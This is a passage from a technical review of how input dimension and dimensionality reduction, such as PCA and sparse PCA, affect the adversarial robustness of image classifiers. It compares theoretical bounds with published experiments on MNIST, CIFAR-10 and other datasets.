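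The starting-weight argument predicts that feature selection improves robustness under ℓ∞, because it lowers √n. Keeping 100 of 784 pixels, for example, lowers it from 28 to 10. PCA should help much less, because it leaves the ℓ2 norm of the weights unchanged. If every component mixes many pixels, the ℓ1 norm of the pixel weights also stays proportional to √784, however few components remain. However, the argument doesn't account for changes in the output's typical size and the margin.

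### Concentration of measure

Another group of results concerns every possible classifier, however it was trained. It uses a fact about high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure: nearly all of the space lies close to any region that fills half of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start with data on a sphere of radius 1:

1. Among all regions that cover half of the sphere, a half-sphere has the smallest surroundings. Its ε-neighbourhood (the region plus everything within ε of it) is the smallest possible.
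2. Even that neighbourhood covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere. With ε = 0.1, this is 62% in 100 dimensions and 99.6% in 1,000.
3. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the sphere. The remaining labels then cover at least half, and almost every point is within ε of them.
4. If the class's data do not pile up in a small area, almost every data point is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε.

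Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 occupy a cube, for which Shafahi and colleagues derive a similar bound. Under ℓ2, the share of a class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density the class reaches, relative to an even spread over the cube. (The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but its proof gives π.) For an evenly spread class, U = 1, and a change of length 1 is enough on 99.3% of inputs. The diagonal of a cube with 784 dimensions is 28, so this is a small change.

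Real image classes are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Even a mild restriction makes U enormous. If a class used only half the range of each of 784 pixels, U would be at least 2⁷⁸⁴, and the bound would be uninformative until ε reached about 13, almost half the diagonal. Under ℓ∞ the bound is weak even for evenly spread data, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge.

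They suggest that preprocessing could increase robustness if it reduces the dimension without raising U much or lowering accuracy. Because their bounds limit even the best possible classifier, the inclusion argument implies that this can hold only if the budget is measured in the reduced space.

Their own experiment shows that the number of pixels matters little to such a limit. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels and proved that the limit in the enlarged images is the original limit with ε multiplied by b. The factor arises because changing all b² copies of a pixel by δ takes an ℓ2 change of bδ. Ordinary networks were nevertheless far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem. Their robustness curve was twice as wide at 56 pixels a side as at 28, and twice as wide again at 112. The vulnerability therefore came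 from ordinary training, as it did with the enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST at 56×56 (3,136 inputs) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs). CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They prefer the explanation that photographs are more varied than digits, which gives a lower U. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that making CIFAR-10 less varied by preprocessing would make its classifiers more robust.

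In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied data on two concentric spheres and proved that any classifier's error rate sets an upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error. On such data, a lossy reduction that increases clean error therefore also lowers this bound.

### Intrinsic dimension

CIFAR-10 and the enlarged digits have about the same number of inputs but probably differ in intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe where the data lie. Amsaleg and colleagues argued in 2017 that vulnerability increases with intrinsic dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues contrast that account, which depends on the data, with their own, which depends only on the network.

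A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example, illustrates why intrinsic dimension might matter. If the data around a point have intrinsic dimension m, the number of neighbours within distance r grows like rᵐ. The 100th nearest neighbour is therefore 100^(1/m) times as far away as the nearest, which is 2.5 times as far when m = 5 but only 1.1 times when m = 50.

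Now suppose the nearest neighbour has the right label, the 100th nearest is the first with a wrong label, and the two lie in perpendicular directions from the input. The attacker moves the input straight towards the wrongly labelled neighbour until that neighbour is the closer one. The required change is 1.06 times the original distance to the nearest neighbour when m = 5, but only 0.09 times that distance when m = 50. In a high-dimensional cloud, all the neighbours are almost equally far away, so a small step can change which is nearest.

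This is a prediction about differences between datasets. Reduction changes the intrinsic dimension only if it removes actual variation in the data. Copying pixels, deleting the copies, or dropping directions along which nothing varies leaves it unchanged. A harsher PCA cutoff can lower it, but projection also brings the examples closer together, so the required change could be a larger fraction of the neighbour distance and still be smaller in absolute terms.

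### Codimension

Codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the intrinsic dimension of the data, or the number of directions that lead away from the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that these directions are a main source of adversarial examples. In their model, the data of each class lie on a low-dimensional surface, and the attacker can move any point on it by up to ε in any direction. A robust classifier therefore has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around each surface, but the training data lie only on the surfaces themselves.

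Adversarial training covers balls of radius ε around the training examples, which may leave most of the tube uncovered. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell derive an upper bound on the covered share for flat surfaces sampled on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the surface itself. For a two-dimensional plane in d dimensions, the bound is π/d, or 31% in 10 dimensions and 0.4% in 784. Covering the tube takes more examples as d grows, although the number needed to cover the plane stays the same.

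To test the effect on networks, they placed 1,000 training points on each of two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, and added coordinates that were zero for every point. Averaged over 20 trainings, white-box ℓ2 attacks using the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it succeeded more easily as the number of empty coordinates grew. Because the data stay the same while the dimension changes, the result implies that removing empty directions should make an ordinarily trained network more robust.

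Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that nearly all the adversarial changes pointed away from the circles. At codimension 1, 88% were within 10° of perpendicular to the data, and at codimension 10, 97% were. Random directions would give about 11% and 41%, so this is good evidence. At codimension 100, the figure was 96%, but random directions would give 92%. At codimension 500, it was 93%, which is less than chance. In high dimensions almost every direction leads away from a curve, so the angles there are weak evidence of what the attack exploits.

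The effect of codimension also depends on the classifier. Nearest-neighbour classification stayed almost perfect on the examples that fooled the networks, at every codimension tested. Those were transfer attacks, but the paper also proves that a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust if the training points are dense enough on the surface, and the required density doesn't depend on d. On MNIST, where the sampling is sparser, an attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled the classifier.

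Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, explain why ordinary training leaves a network exposed in empty directions. They consider data in a flat subspace and a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are trained by gradient descent:

1. Each training step changes a neuron's weight vector by a combination of training inputs.
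2. All training inputs lie in the subspace, so the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value.
3. These leftover weights never affect clean accuracy, because no real input has a perpendicular part.
4. An attacker can add a perpendicular part, and the leftover weights then change the output.

They prove that the gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least √(kℓ/2md), where d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ is the number of dimensions the data does not occupy, and k of the m hidden neurons are active. For data that occupies 32 of 784 dimensions, with half of the neurons active, the bound is 0.49. If the gradient stayed constant, a change of length about 6 would reduce a score of 3 to zero. For comparison, an input with values of typical size 1 has a length of about 28.

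A large gradient at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example, since the gradient may change as the attacker moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that moving far enough along a single perpendicular direction can flip the label of any input. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m−1)·log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden neurons for 784 input dimensions. They call this condition a limitation of their technique, and their experiments suggest that the effect extends to larger networks.

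One experiment used MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components but still represented as 784 pixels. A three-layer network was trained on this data, and 200 images were attacked with projected gradient descent under ℓ2. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor increased the change needed to fool the network, both for attacks perpendicular to the data and for unrestricted ones, but made almost no difference to attacks within the 32 dimensions. In theory, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has a similar effect because it shrinks the weights left over from initialization by a constant factor at every training step.

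This experiment varies the starting weights and keeps the dimension fixed, so it doesn't compare robustness before and after reduction. But projecting every input before it reaches the network removes the perpendicular part of any attack. If a practitioner projects only the training images and then feeds raw images to the finished network, an attacker can still use the leftover weights. Smaller starting weights or weight decay could give much the same protection without projection.

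Real data rarely leave a direction empty. Melamed and colleagues needed 86 components to capture 90% of the variance on MNIST and 98 on CIFAR-10. For 95%, they needed 153 and 216. Training adjusts weights along the remaining directions too, and some of those directions help to separate the classes. The surface that holds the data may also be curved. PCA would remove all the empty coordinates from the two circles, but the attacker could still move a point off its circle within that circle's plane. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that networks' decision boundaries lie close to the surfaces that hold the data. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also treats the gap between the number of inputs and the intrinsic dimension as a source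 of vulnerability.

### A test with image resolution

Enlarged digits and zero-padded circles are artificial. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead took high-resolution images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
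- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of 10 generators made each one.

For every dataset and size, they trained four network types under each of four conditions: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. This made 192 networks in total.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already developed a way to estimate concentration from a dataset, but work of this kind had used only small images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues first checked whether the classes are spread out enough for the concentration results to apply. They drew a box around each class, aligned with its principal components, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of dimensions. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then e^(−λ). For VegSeed,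 λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, so the mean side length fell from 0.45 to 0.05.

Shafahi and colleagues' bound is useless for classes this compact. At 64 pixels, λ averaged 1.82 for VegSeed, so the bound guarantees nothing until the mean squared change per pixel value reaches about 0.58. The actual attacks needed less than 0.001. The increase in λ with image size may be partly an artefact, however. To fill the box, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned each class's 300 seed photographs into about 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. Images at 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and a sample barely larger than that tends to understate the spread in the directions where the data vary least.

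Compact classes don't guarantee robustness either, since the classes also have to be far enough apart. The researchers therefore attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, tuned to find the smallest ℓ2 change to each image that fools them. They report the mean squared error (MSE) enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. MSE is the squared change averaged over all n colour values in the image, three per pixel, so the total ℓ2 change is √(n × MSE). For square images, n is 12,288 at 64 pixels a side and 480,000 at 400.

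The table gives the published MSE for adversarially trained networks and the ℓ2 change calculated from it.

| Dataset and network | MSE at 64 | MSE at 400 | ℓ2 change at 64 | ℓ2 change at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust at each size | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| VegSeed, ResNet50 | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 | 4.55 |
| Food-30, ResNet50 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.97 | 5.22 |
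| ResynthDB, ResNet50 | 5.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases. Their MSE results support this in every row. For the most robust VegSeed networks, the MSE falls by a factor of 15, partly because the comparison is between an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet50 at 400. For ResNet50 alone, it falls by a factor of 5.6. Measured by total ℓ2 change, however, larger images are harder to attack in VegSeed and Food-30, and easier only in ResynthDB.

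MSE and ℓ2 disagree because images of different sizes lie in different input spaces. When shrinking is a preprocessing step, the attacker always edits the original image, so both measures apply to the same space and give the same ranking. Suppose a pipeline shrinks a 400-pixel seed photograph to 64 pixels before ResNet50 classifies it. If shrinking averages whole blocks of pixels, an ℓ2 change of 1.72 in the small image requires a change of 6.25 × 1.72 = 10.8 in the original. Attacking the network that takes full-size images requires a change of only 4.55, so shrinking more than doubles the change the attacker needs.

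But some resizing software doesn't average whole blocks. Plain bilinear interpolation calculates each new pixel from only the four nearest old ones. The attacker then has to change only the pixels used in the calculation, which requires an ℓ2 change in the original of between 1.7 and 3.4. This is less than 4.55, so the same reduction in size would make the attack easier. The effect of shrinking therefore depends on the resizing method as well as the number of pixels that remain.

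Results for one of the four network types also cast doubt on input dimension as the cause. This type uses CLIP, a pre-trained image model that takes only 224×224-pixel images, so the researchers first resized every image to that size. The number of inputs to the network never changed, yet the undefended version's MSE on VegSeed fell tenfold between the smallest and largest images. This may be because the larger images contain finer detail, or because the attacker has more freedom to add such detail.

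The study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues appears to contradict Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who got better results from adversarial training on full-size photographs. The results may differ because the studies treat accuracy differently. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and their networks for smaller images usually had lower clean accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared vulnerability at equal accuracy, over a range of training strengths. Smaller images can be harder to attack once classified correctly but still be a worse choice overall if the network misclassifies more of them before any attack.

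### Fragility from using too little of the input

The theories of input dimension and codimension attribute the attacker's success to extra directions. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, argue instead that networks are vulnerable because they compress their input to a few features and classify by those alone. On their account, an attacker has to change only those features, whereas an optimal classifier would use all the evidence and force the attacker to change much more.

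In the earlier example with 25 equal features, a classifier that used all of them had an ℓ2 radius of 5. A classifier that used only one would have a radius of 1, which is 1/√25 as large.

Gao and colleagues prove a loss of this order for a particular dataset. They take every vector z of d entries, each +1 or −1, and multiply it by a random d×d matrix A to get an input x = Az. The label is the last entry of z. With high probability, the distance between any two inputs from different classes is at least proportional to √d, so a classifier that picks the nearest data point has a radius that grows with √d. A linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every input can be fooled by a change whose size doesn't grow with d, so its robustness is about 1/√d of the best possible.

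The reason is that the other columns of A can't influence the output. The network's combined weight vector v must satisfy v·Az = the last entry of z for every z, so v has to be perpendicular to every column of A except the last. Only one direction in d dimensions is. The last column has only a small component along that direction, typically of size 1, and the attacker has to cancel only that component.

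Only one linear function produces the required outputs in this example, so the example doesn't show a network ignoring evidence it could have used. Adversarial training could improve the function only by changing those outputs. The nearest-point classifier does better because its boundary can curve. For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues prove that, near a given input, an attacker needs only the part of the difference between two classes that lies along the gradients of the two class scores. If that part is a fifth of the full difference, a fifth of the change is enough. They don't establish how small the part will be in a trained network.

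Their published tests use linear networks. In ten networks trained with d = 12, they measured the cosine of the angle between the direction the network used and the direction that best separates the classes. This cosine is the fraction of the full change that an attacker needs. In nine networks, it was between 0.17 and 0.60 and within 0.05 of the predicted value. In the tenth, it was 0.78 against a prediction of 0.07, but that network didn't meet a condition the prediction requires. Averages for dimensions from 7 to 17 also matched the predictions. Gao and colleagues report similar compression in nonlinear networks on MNIST and ImageNet. None of these tests compares a network before and after dimensionality reduction.

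Still, compression before training has a definite drawback on this account. A projection discards part of the difference between the classes, which shortens the distance an attacker has to cover. The network may then compress what remains even further.

For a linear classifier, one formula covers both kinds of explanation. If the class means are +μ and −μ and the boundary passes halfway between them, the ℓ2 radius at either mean is ‖μ‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weight vector and μ. Leftover or accidental weights in useless directions make the cosine smaller, and so does ignoring useful features. Dropping inputs can raise the cosine, but it never lengthens μ. In the earlier example with one fragile feature, dropping that feature shortened μ from 2.002 to 2 and raised the cosine from 0.06 to 1. Cutting 25 equally useful features to 9 shortened μ from 5 to 3 and could not raise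 the cosine, which was already 1.

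## Experiments with PCA before image classifiers

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly applied PCA to the inputs of small image classifiers, mostly on MNIST, and tested the classifiers with adversarial attacks. PCA usually made fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer, harder to fool. It helped convolutional networks only slightly or not at all. Combining PCA with adversarial training produced results ranging from a partial gain in robustness to a loss.

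### The first white-box tests

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the principal components of the 60,000 MNIST training images, kept the top k, and trained a new classifier on those k coordinates. They then attacked the whole pipeline, including the PCA step, on the 10,000 test images. Their main network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

The table shows white-box attack success rates among images that the pipeline had classified correctly. The ℓ2 gradient step is a variant of fast gradient sign that moves a distance ε along the gradient itself.

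| Attack | Budget | All pixels | 40 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, ℓ2 | 1.0 | 41.4% | 16.7% |
| Gradient step, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 72.4% | 39.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 41.6% | 10.1% |
| Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ | 0.11 | 91.6% | 48.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% |

Clean accuracy fell from 97.47% to 96.71% with 40 components, and by at most about 0.2 points with 60 to 331 components. This loss is too small to cancel the gain in robustness. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack with a budget of 1.0, PCA raises the share of all test images classified correctly from about 34% to about 68%.

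The paper's abstract claims a twofold increase in the resources a white-box attacker needs. For the network, this holds only under the fast gradient sign attack, where the perturbation budget needed to fool 90% of the images rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the budget rose from 1.5 to 2.16, a factor of 1.44. Fast gradient sign is the weaker attack and may exaggerate the benefit, although the two attacks also use different norms.

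Bhagoji and colleagues also tested anti-whitening, which shrinks the low-variance components instead of dropping them. When each component was multiplied by its variance, the ℓ2 gradient step succeeded on 17.1% of images at a budget of 1.0 and on 34.4% at 1.5. This is about as robust as PCA with 40 components, and clean accuracy was higher, at 97.32%. The network still received every component, so the added robustness can't have come from having fewer inputs. More likely, both transformations make it harder for the network to rely on directions in which the data vary little.

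PCA helped a linear SVM much more. When the SVM used all 784 pixels, an attacker needed an ℓ2 budget of only 0.16 to make it misclassify half of the test images. With 80 components, the attacker needed 0.95, nearly six times as much, while clean accuracy fell from 91.52% to 90.64%. (The paper's summary table gives this loss as 0.22 points, but the accuracies differ by 0.88.) However, Bhagoji and colleagues plot this trade-off for only one strength of the SVM's regulariser. A stronger penalty on all weights would also discourage large weights on low-variance components, so it may provide some of the gain without PCA.

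The SVM results also show how much a transfer attack can overstate robustness. At ε = 0.5, the white-box attack fooled the SVM without PCA on 99% of images. With 80 components, a white-box attack that accounted for the PCA step succeeded on 19.75%, but a transfer attack using changes computed on the SVM without PCA succeeded on only 2%.

Bhagoji and colleagues' only other dataset was a collection of smartphone recordings of people walking, climbing or descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. Each example has 561 features derived from the phone's accelerometer and gyroscope. They trained a linear SVM on data from 21 people and tested it on data from nine others, using white-box ℓ2 attacks on the 561 features. Reducing the features to 70 principal components lowered attack success at ε = 0.5 from 77.3% to 48.3%, and clean accuracy from 96.67% to 94.37%. The perturbation size needed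 for 90% attack success rose from 0.65 to 0.93, a factor of 1.4, though the paper's text calls it a twofold increase. They didn't report results for a neural network on this dataset, so this result supports PCA only for linear classifiers.

### A stronger baseline

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the MNIST defence with the same fully connected network. They trained 26 versions with between 9 and 784 principal components and measured the average change that a targeted white-box ℓ2 attack needed to make each one predict a particular wrong class. The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring nearly three times as much change as the version with all 784. Every version with more than 25 components had a clean accuracy of at least 97%.

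This is a larger gain than Bhagoji and colleagues measured. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because an untargeted attacker can choose the closest wrong class, and the budget that fools 90% of images may grow by a different factor from the average. Both papers report, however, that PCA makes this network harder to fool.

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless concluded from two further comparisons that the defence fails. An ordinary convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, was both more accurate (99.5%) and harder to fool than the best PCA version. They then trained a convolutional network on images reconstructed from the top principal components. With 25 or more components, it reached 99% clean accuracy but was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

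Adding PCA would help someone who already has a fully connected digit classifier and can't replace it. Someone who is free to choose any digit classifier should choose the convolutional network, which is better on both measures and would gain nothing from PCA. A paper that tests only fully connected networks can therefore report a real improvement that is of little use for image classification.

Bhagoji and colleagues give a partial reply in their paper. They say they aim to increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the defence hasn't failed just because an attack still finds one. This is a fair answer to Carlini and Wagner's verdict that the defence is "not secure against white-box attacks", since an attacker who can change the image enough can fool almost any classifier. But it does not answer the comparison with a convolutional network, which was based on distance.

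Convolutional networks suit only data with a spatial or temporal layout, because they assume that neighbouring inputs are related. That isn't true of a table listing a program's properties or a customer's transactions, so a fully connected network is a reasonable baseline for such data. But experiments on digits are weak evidence about these tables, because the low-variance directions in a table may have nothing in common with those in images of handwriting.

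Bhagoji and colleagues had already found only a marginal gain in robustness for a convolutional network. They suggested that PCA removes local detail that the convolutional layers need. This may explain lost accuracy, but it doesn't explain Carlini and Wagner's result well, because their reconstructed images kept enough detail for 99% accuracy and robustness still didn't improve.

### Where adversarial changes lie among the components

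The case for PCA assumes that adversarial changes depend heavily on low-variance components. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported evidence of this before either paper. They found that adversarial images have unusually large coordinates along the lowest-variance components, and proposed using this to detect attacks.

Carlini and Wagner found the same pattern on MNIST and traced it to how the dataset was made. Its creators centred small digits in a larger frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack that makes a few border pixels slightly grey therefore gives the image values on these components that no real digit has. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection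 by changing only the first components.

The empty border may also help explain why PCA helps fully connected networks and not convolutional ones. In a fully connected network, each border pixel has its own weights. Training leaves these weights close to their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit, as in Melamed and colleagues' analysis of unused directions. A convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere, so training on the middle of the image also adjusts the weights applied at the border. If so, PCA reduces a weakness that convolutional networks mostly don't have.

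Some of the gain in robustness must come from dropping components along which the digits vary, because removing the empty directions can't explain all of it. An SVM's regulariser already pushes the weights of empty pixels to zero, yet the SVM gained more robustness from PCA than the network did. In Carlini and Wagner's test, robustness was also greatest with 25 components, although PCA removes the empty directions even when it keeps many more components than that.

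Results on larger images don't settle where the changes lie. Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, studied networks trained on ImageNet, but applied PCA to the rows of one image at a time. Their components therefore describe patterns within a single picture, and say nothing about the directions in which the whole dataset varies. The method works as follows:

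1. Split a 224×224 image into 224 components.
2. Rebuild the image from the strongest components only, starting with all of them and dropping the weakest one by one.
3. Record the point at which the network stops predicting the class it gave the full image, and how confident it was in that class just before.

These two numbers differed between ordinary and adversarial images. Jere and colleagues trained simple detectors on them, using three networks and three attacks, with 100 adversarial images for each pairing of network and attack. The detectors were 93.36% accurate on average when tested across other networks and attacks. This suggests that a network's mistaken predictions depend on different parts of an image than its correct ones. But none of the attacks was designed to avoid the detectors, and Jere and colleagues didn't train any classifier on reduced images. They also cite Carlini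 and Wagner as showing that PCA is an effective defence on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner concluded nearly the opposite.

In the dataset-wide measurements described earlier, the components that contributed most were in the middle of the variance ranking, so a PCA cutoff that removes them will often remove useful information too.

### PCA compared with a learned projection

Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022), in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, tested whether PCA still improves on a first layer that could learn the same projection in training. They compared four kinds of network:

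- The baseline starts with a linear layer that reduces the image to m numbers, and learns this layer together with the rest of the network.
- The random version uses a fixed random projection to m numbers.
- The PCA version uses the top m components, which stay fixed during training.
- The reconstruction version converts the m components back into an image before passing it on.

Al-Najjar and Megyeri placed zero, one, two or four hidden layers of 256 neurons after the PCA projection. They trained these networks on MNIST with 16 to 458 components and on Fashion-MNIST with 2 to 619. They attacked the full pipeline with 100 steps of projected gradient descent from 10 random starting points. The perturbation budgets were 10 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

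With ordinary training, both PCA versions had higher robust accuracy than the baseline and the random projection in all three norms. The learned baseline was more accurate on clean images when m was small, but this advantage disappeared as hidden layers were added. The robustness results support Bhagoji and colleagues' claim that ordinary training doesn't find the more robust projection. They also show that the choice of directions matters, because the random projection reduces the image to the same number of values without the same benefit.

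Robustness was highest at an intermediate number of components, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST. The percentage of variance retained is a poor guide to the number of components when comparing papers. Al-Najjar and Megyeri needed 281 components to retain 99% of the variance in MNIST, while Bhagoji and colleagues needed 331. Al-Najjar and Megyeri seem not to have subtracted the average image first, so their first component's share of the variance includes brightness common to all the digits.

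Al-Najjar and Megyeri reported accuracy only as curves. Judging by the scales of the plots, ℓ∞ robust accuracy after ordinary training reached at most about 60% on MNIST and 25% on Fashion-MNIST. With adversarial training, the scales go up to about 90% and 70%. PCA improved on an undefended network but was far from a substitute for adversarial training. Al-Najjar and Megyeri also recommended the reconstruction version for convolutional networks but did not test it on one. Carlini and Wagner had already found no gain from that combination.

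### PCA combined with adversarial training

Bhagoji and colleagues proposed combining PCA with adversarial training but left the experiment to future work. Al-Najjar and Megyeri ran it by training the same networks on ℓ∞ adversarial examples with a budget of 0.1. PCA still increased robust accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Clean accuracy and ℓ∞ robust accuracy were about the same as for the baseline.

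This pattern fits the argument that dimensionality reduction can help only by changing which classifier the training finds. Adversarial training already optimizes the classifier to resist ℓ∞ attacks, so PCA has little to add against them. The training did not include ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, so PCA could still lead to a classifier that resists those better. PCA may therefore be useful when the defender doesn't know which kind of attack to expect.

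*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) reports a later experiment with a worse outcome. The experiment used deep linearly gated networks, which consist of two parallel networks. The first is entirely linear, and its outputs switch neurons in the second on or off. Each of these gates flips when the input crosses a flat boundary, which makes the network easier to analyse than an ordinary one.

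Rao and colleagues put a fixed PCA projection at the input of these networks and widened the later layers to make up for the lost capacity. They trained and tested the networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using white-box projected gradient descent with 40 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Under adversarial training, PCA substantially lowered both clean and robust accuracy, though they show the size of the drop only in a graph.

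The networks without PCA were already poor, which makes the result hard to generalise. Rao and colleagues give these accuracies for fully connected gated networks, 128 neurons wide, without PCA:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 97.7% | 1.6% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 88.6% | 3.7% |
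| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 62.6% | 40.2% |

Adversarial training alone had thus lowered the MNIST network's clean accuracy by more than 31 points. A convolutional gated network kept 97.5% clean accuracy and reached 78.9% under the same attack, so a robust digit classifier was possible at this perturbation budget. PCA may have harmed networks that were already learning the task poorly. Al-Najjar and Megyeri's results at a third of the budget suggest that PCA might do less harm to a network that trains well.

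Rao and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict of aims. They argue that PCA minimises the distance between the data and a flat surface, while adversarial training moves the gates' boundaries away from the data. But the surface onto which PCA projects the images is not a gate's boundary, and bringing the images closer to that surface doesn't by itself bring them closer to a boundary.

Another possible explanation follows from the radius formula. To be robust to an ℓ∞ budget as large as 0.3, a network needs gates whose absolute pixel weights have a small sum. After PCA, every gate mixes components that usually involve many pixels, so a network given only a few components may be unable to form such gates. Rao and colleagues' other measurements are compatible with this explanation. In networks without PCA, gates were more closely aligned with the top components after ordinary training than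 after adversarial training. However, the alignment measure also depends on the size of the weights, so smaller weights in the adversarially trained networks could produce the same difference.

### Sparse PCA

If components that mix many pixels cause the problem under ℓ∞, components that use only a few should help. Steunou and colleagues tested this with sparse PCA, which limits the total size of the weights so that most become zero. On MNIST, each sparse component used roughly 39 of the 784 pixels, or about 5%.

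The experiments compared ordinary and sparse PCA, each with 100 to 200 components and followed by a network with two hidden layers. The datasets were MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with greyscale pictures of aeroplanes and frogs. Three of the four attacks were white-box: fast gradient sign, projected gradient descent, and a variant of gradient descent with momentum. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and uses only the network's outputs.

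Sparse PCA did better than ordinary PCA throughout. Under the fast gradient sign attack on MNIST, accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 was above 95% for sparse PCA and below 80% for ordinary PCA. At 0.2, it was around 70% for sparse PCA and close to chance for ordinary PCA. Steunou and colleagues report a larger gap under the two iterative attacks and a similar pattern on the aeroplane and frog images, but present these results mainly as curves. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for both methods.

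Under Square Attack, sparse PCA had only a slight advantage. This could be because the attack is weaker and so shows less difference between the methods. It could also mean that some of the white-box gap comes from gradient masking. If Square Attack ever beat the gradient attacks on the same network, that would be a sign of masking, but the paper doesn't discuss whether this happened.

The ℓ2 experiments used the same range of budgets, from 0.01 to 0.20, which is very small for that norm. On Bhagoji and colleagues' undefended MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a budget of 1.0 to succeed on about 65% of images. The ℓ2 curves therefore provide little evidence of how sparse PCA would perform against an attacker with a more typical budget.

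The published comparison also has no network trained on the original pixels, so it shows that sparse PCA is more robust than ordinary PCA, but not that it is more robust than using no PCA. Rao and colleagues' experiment suggests that ordinary PCA can itself reduce robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Sparse PCA might only avoid some of that loss.

Steunou and colleagues explain the benefit with the radius formula. If the rows of a matrix W are the components, a linear classifier with weights u on those components has pixel weights Wᵀu. They argue that setting many entries of W to zero reduces both ‖Wᵀu‖₁ and ‖Wᵀu‖₂, which increases the radius under ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

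This is right for one component under ℓ∞. The absolute weights sum to 28 for a component that uses all 784 pixels equally, as in the earlier example, and to √39, or about 6.2, for one that uses 39 pixels equally. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore move the sparse component only 22% as far.

The advantage of sparse components can disappear when the classifier combines many of them. Suppose it gives equal weight to 20 sparse components that use different pixels. They cover 780 pixels in total, and if the vector of pixel weights u has length 1, the absolute weights again sum to about 28. Sparsity therefore helps most when each decision depends on only a few components.

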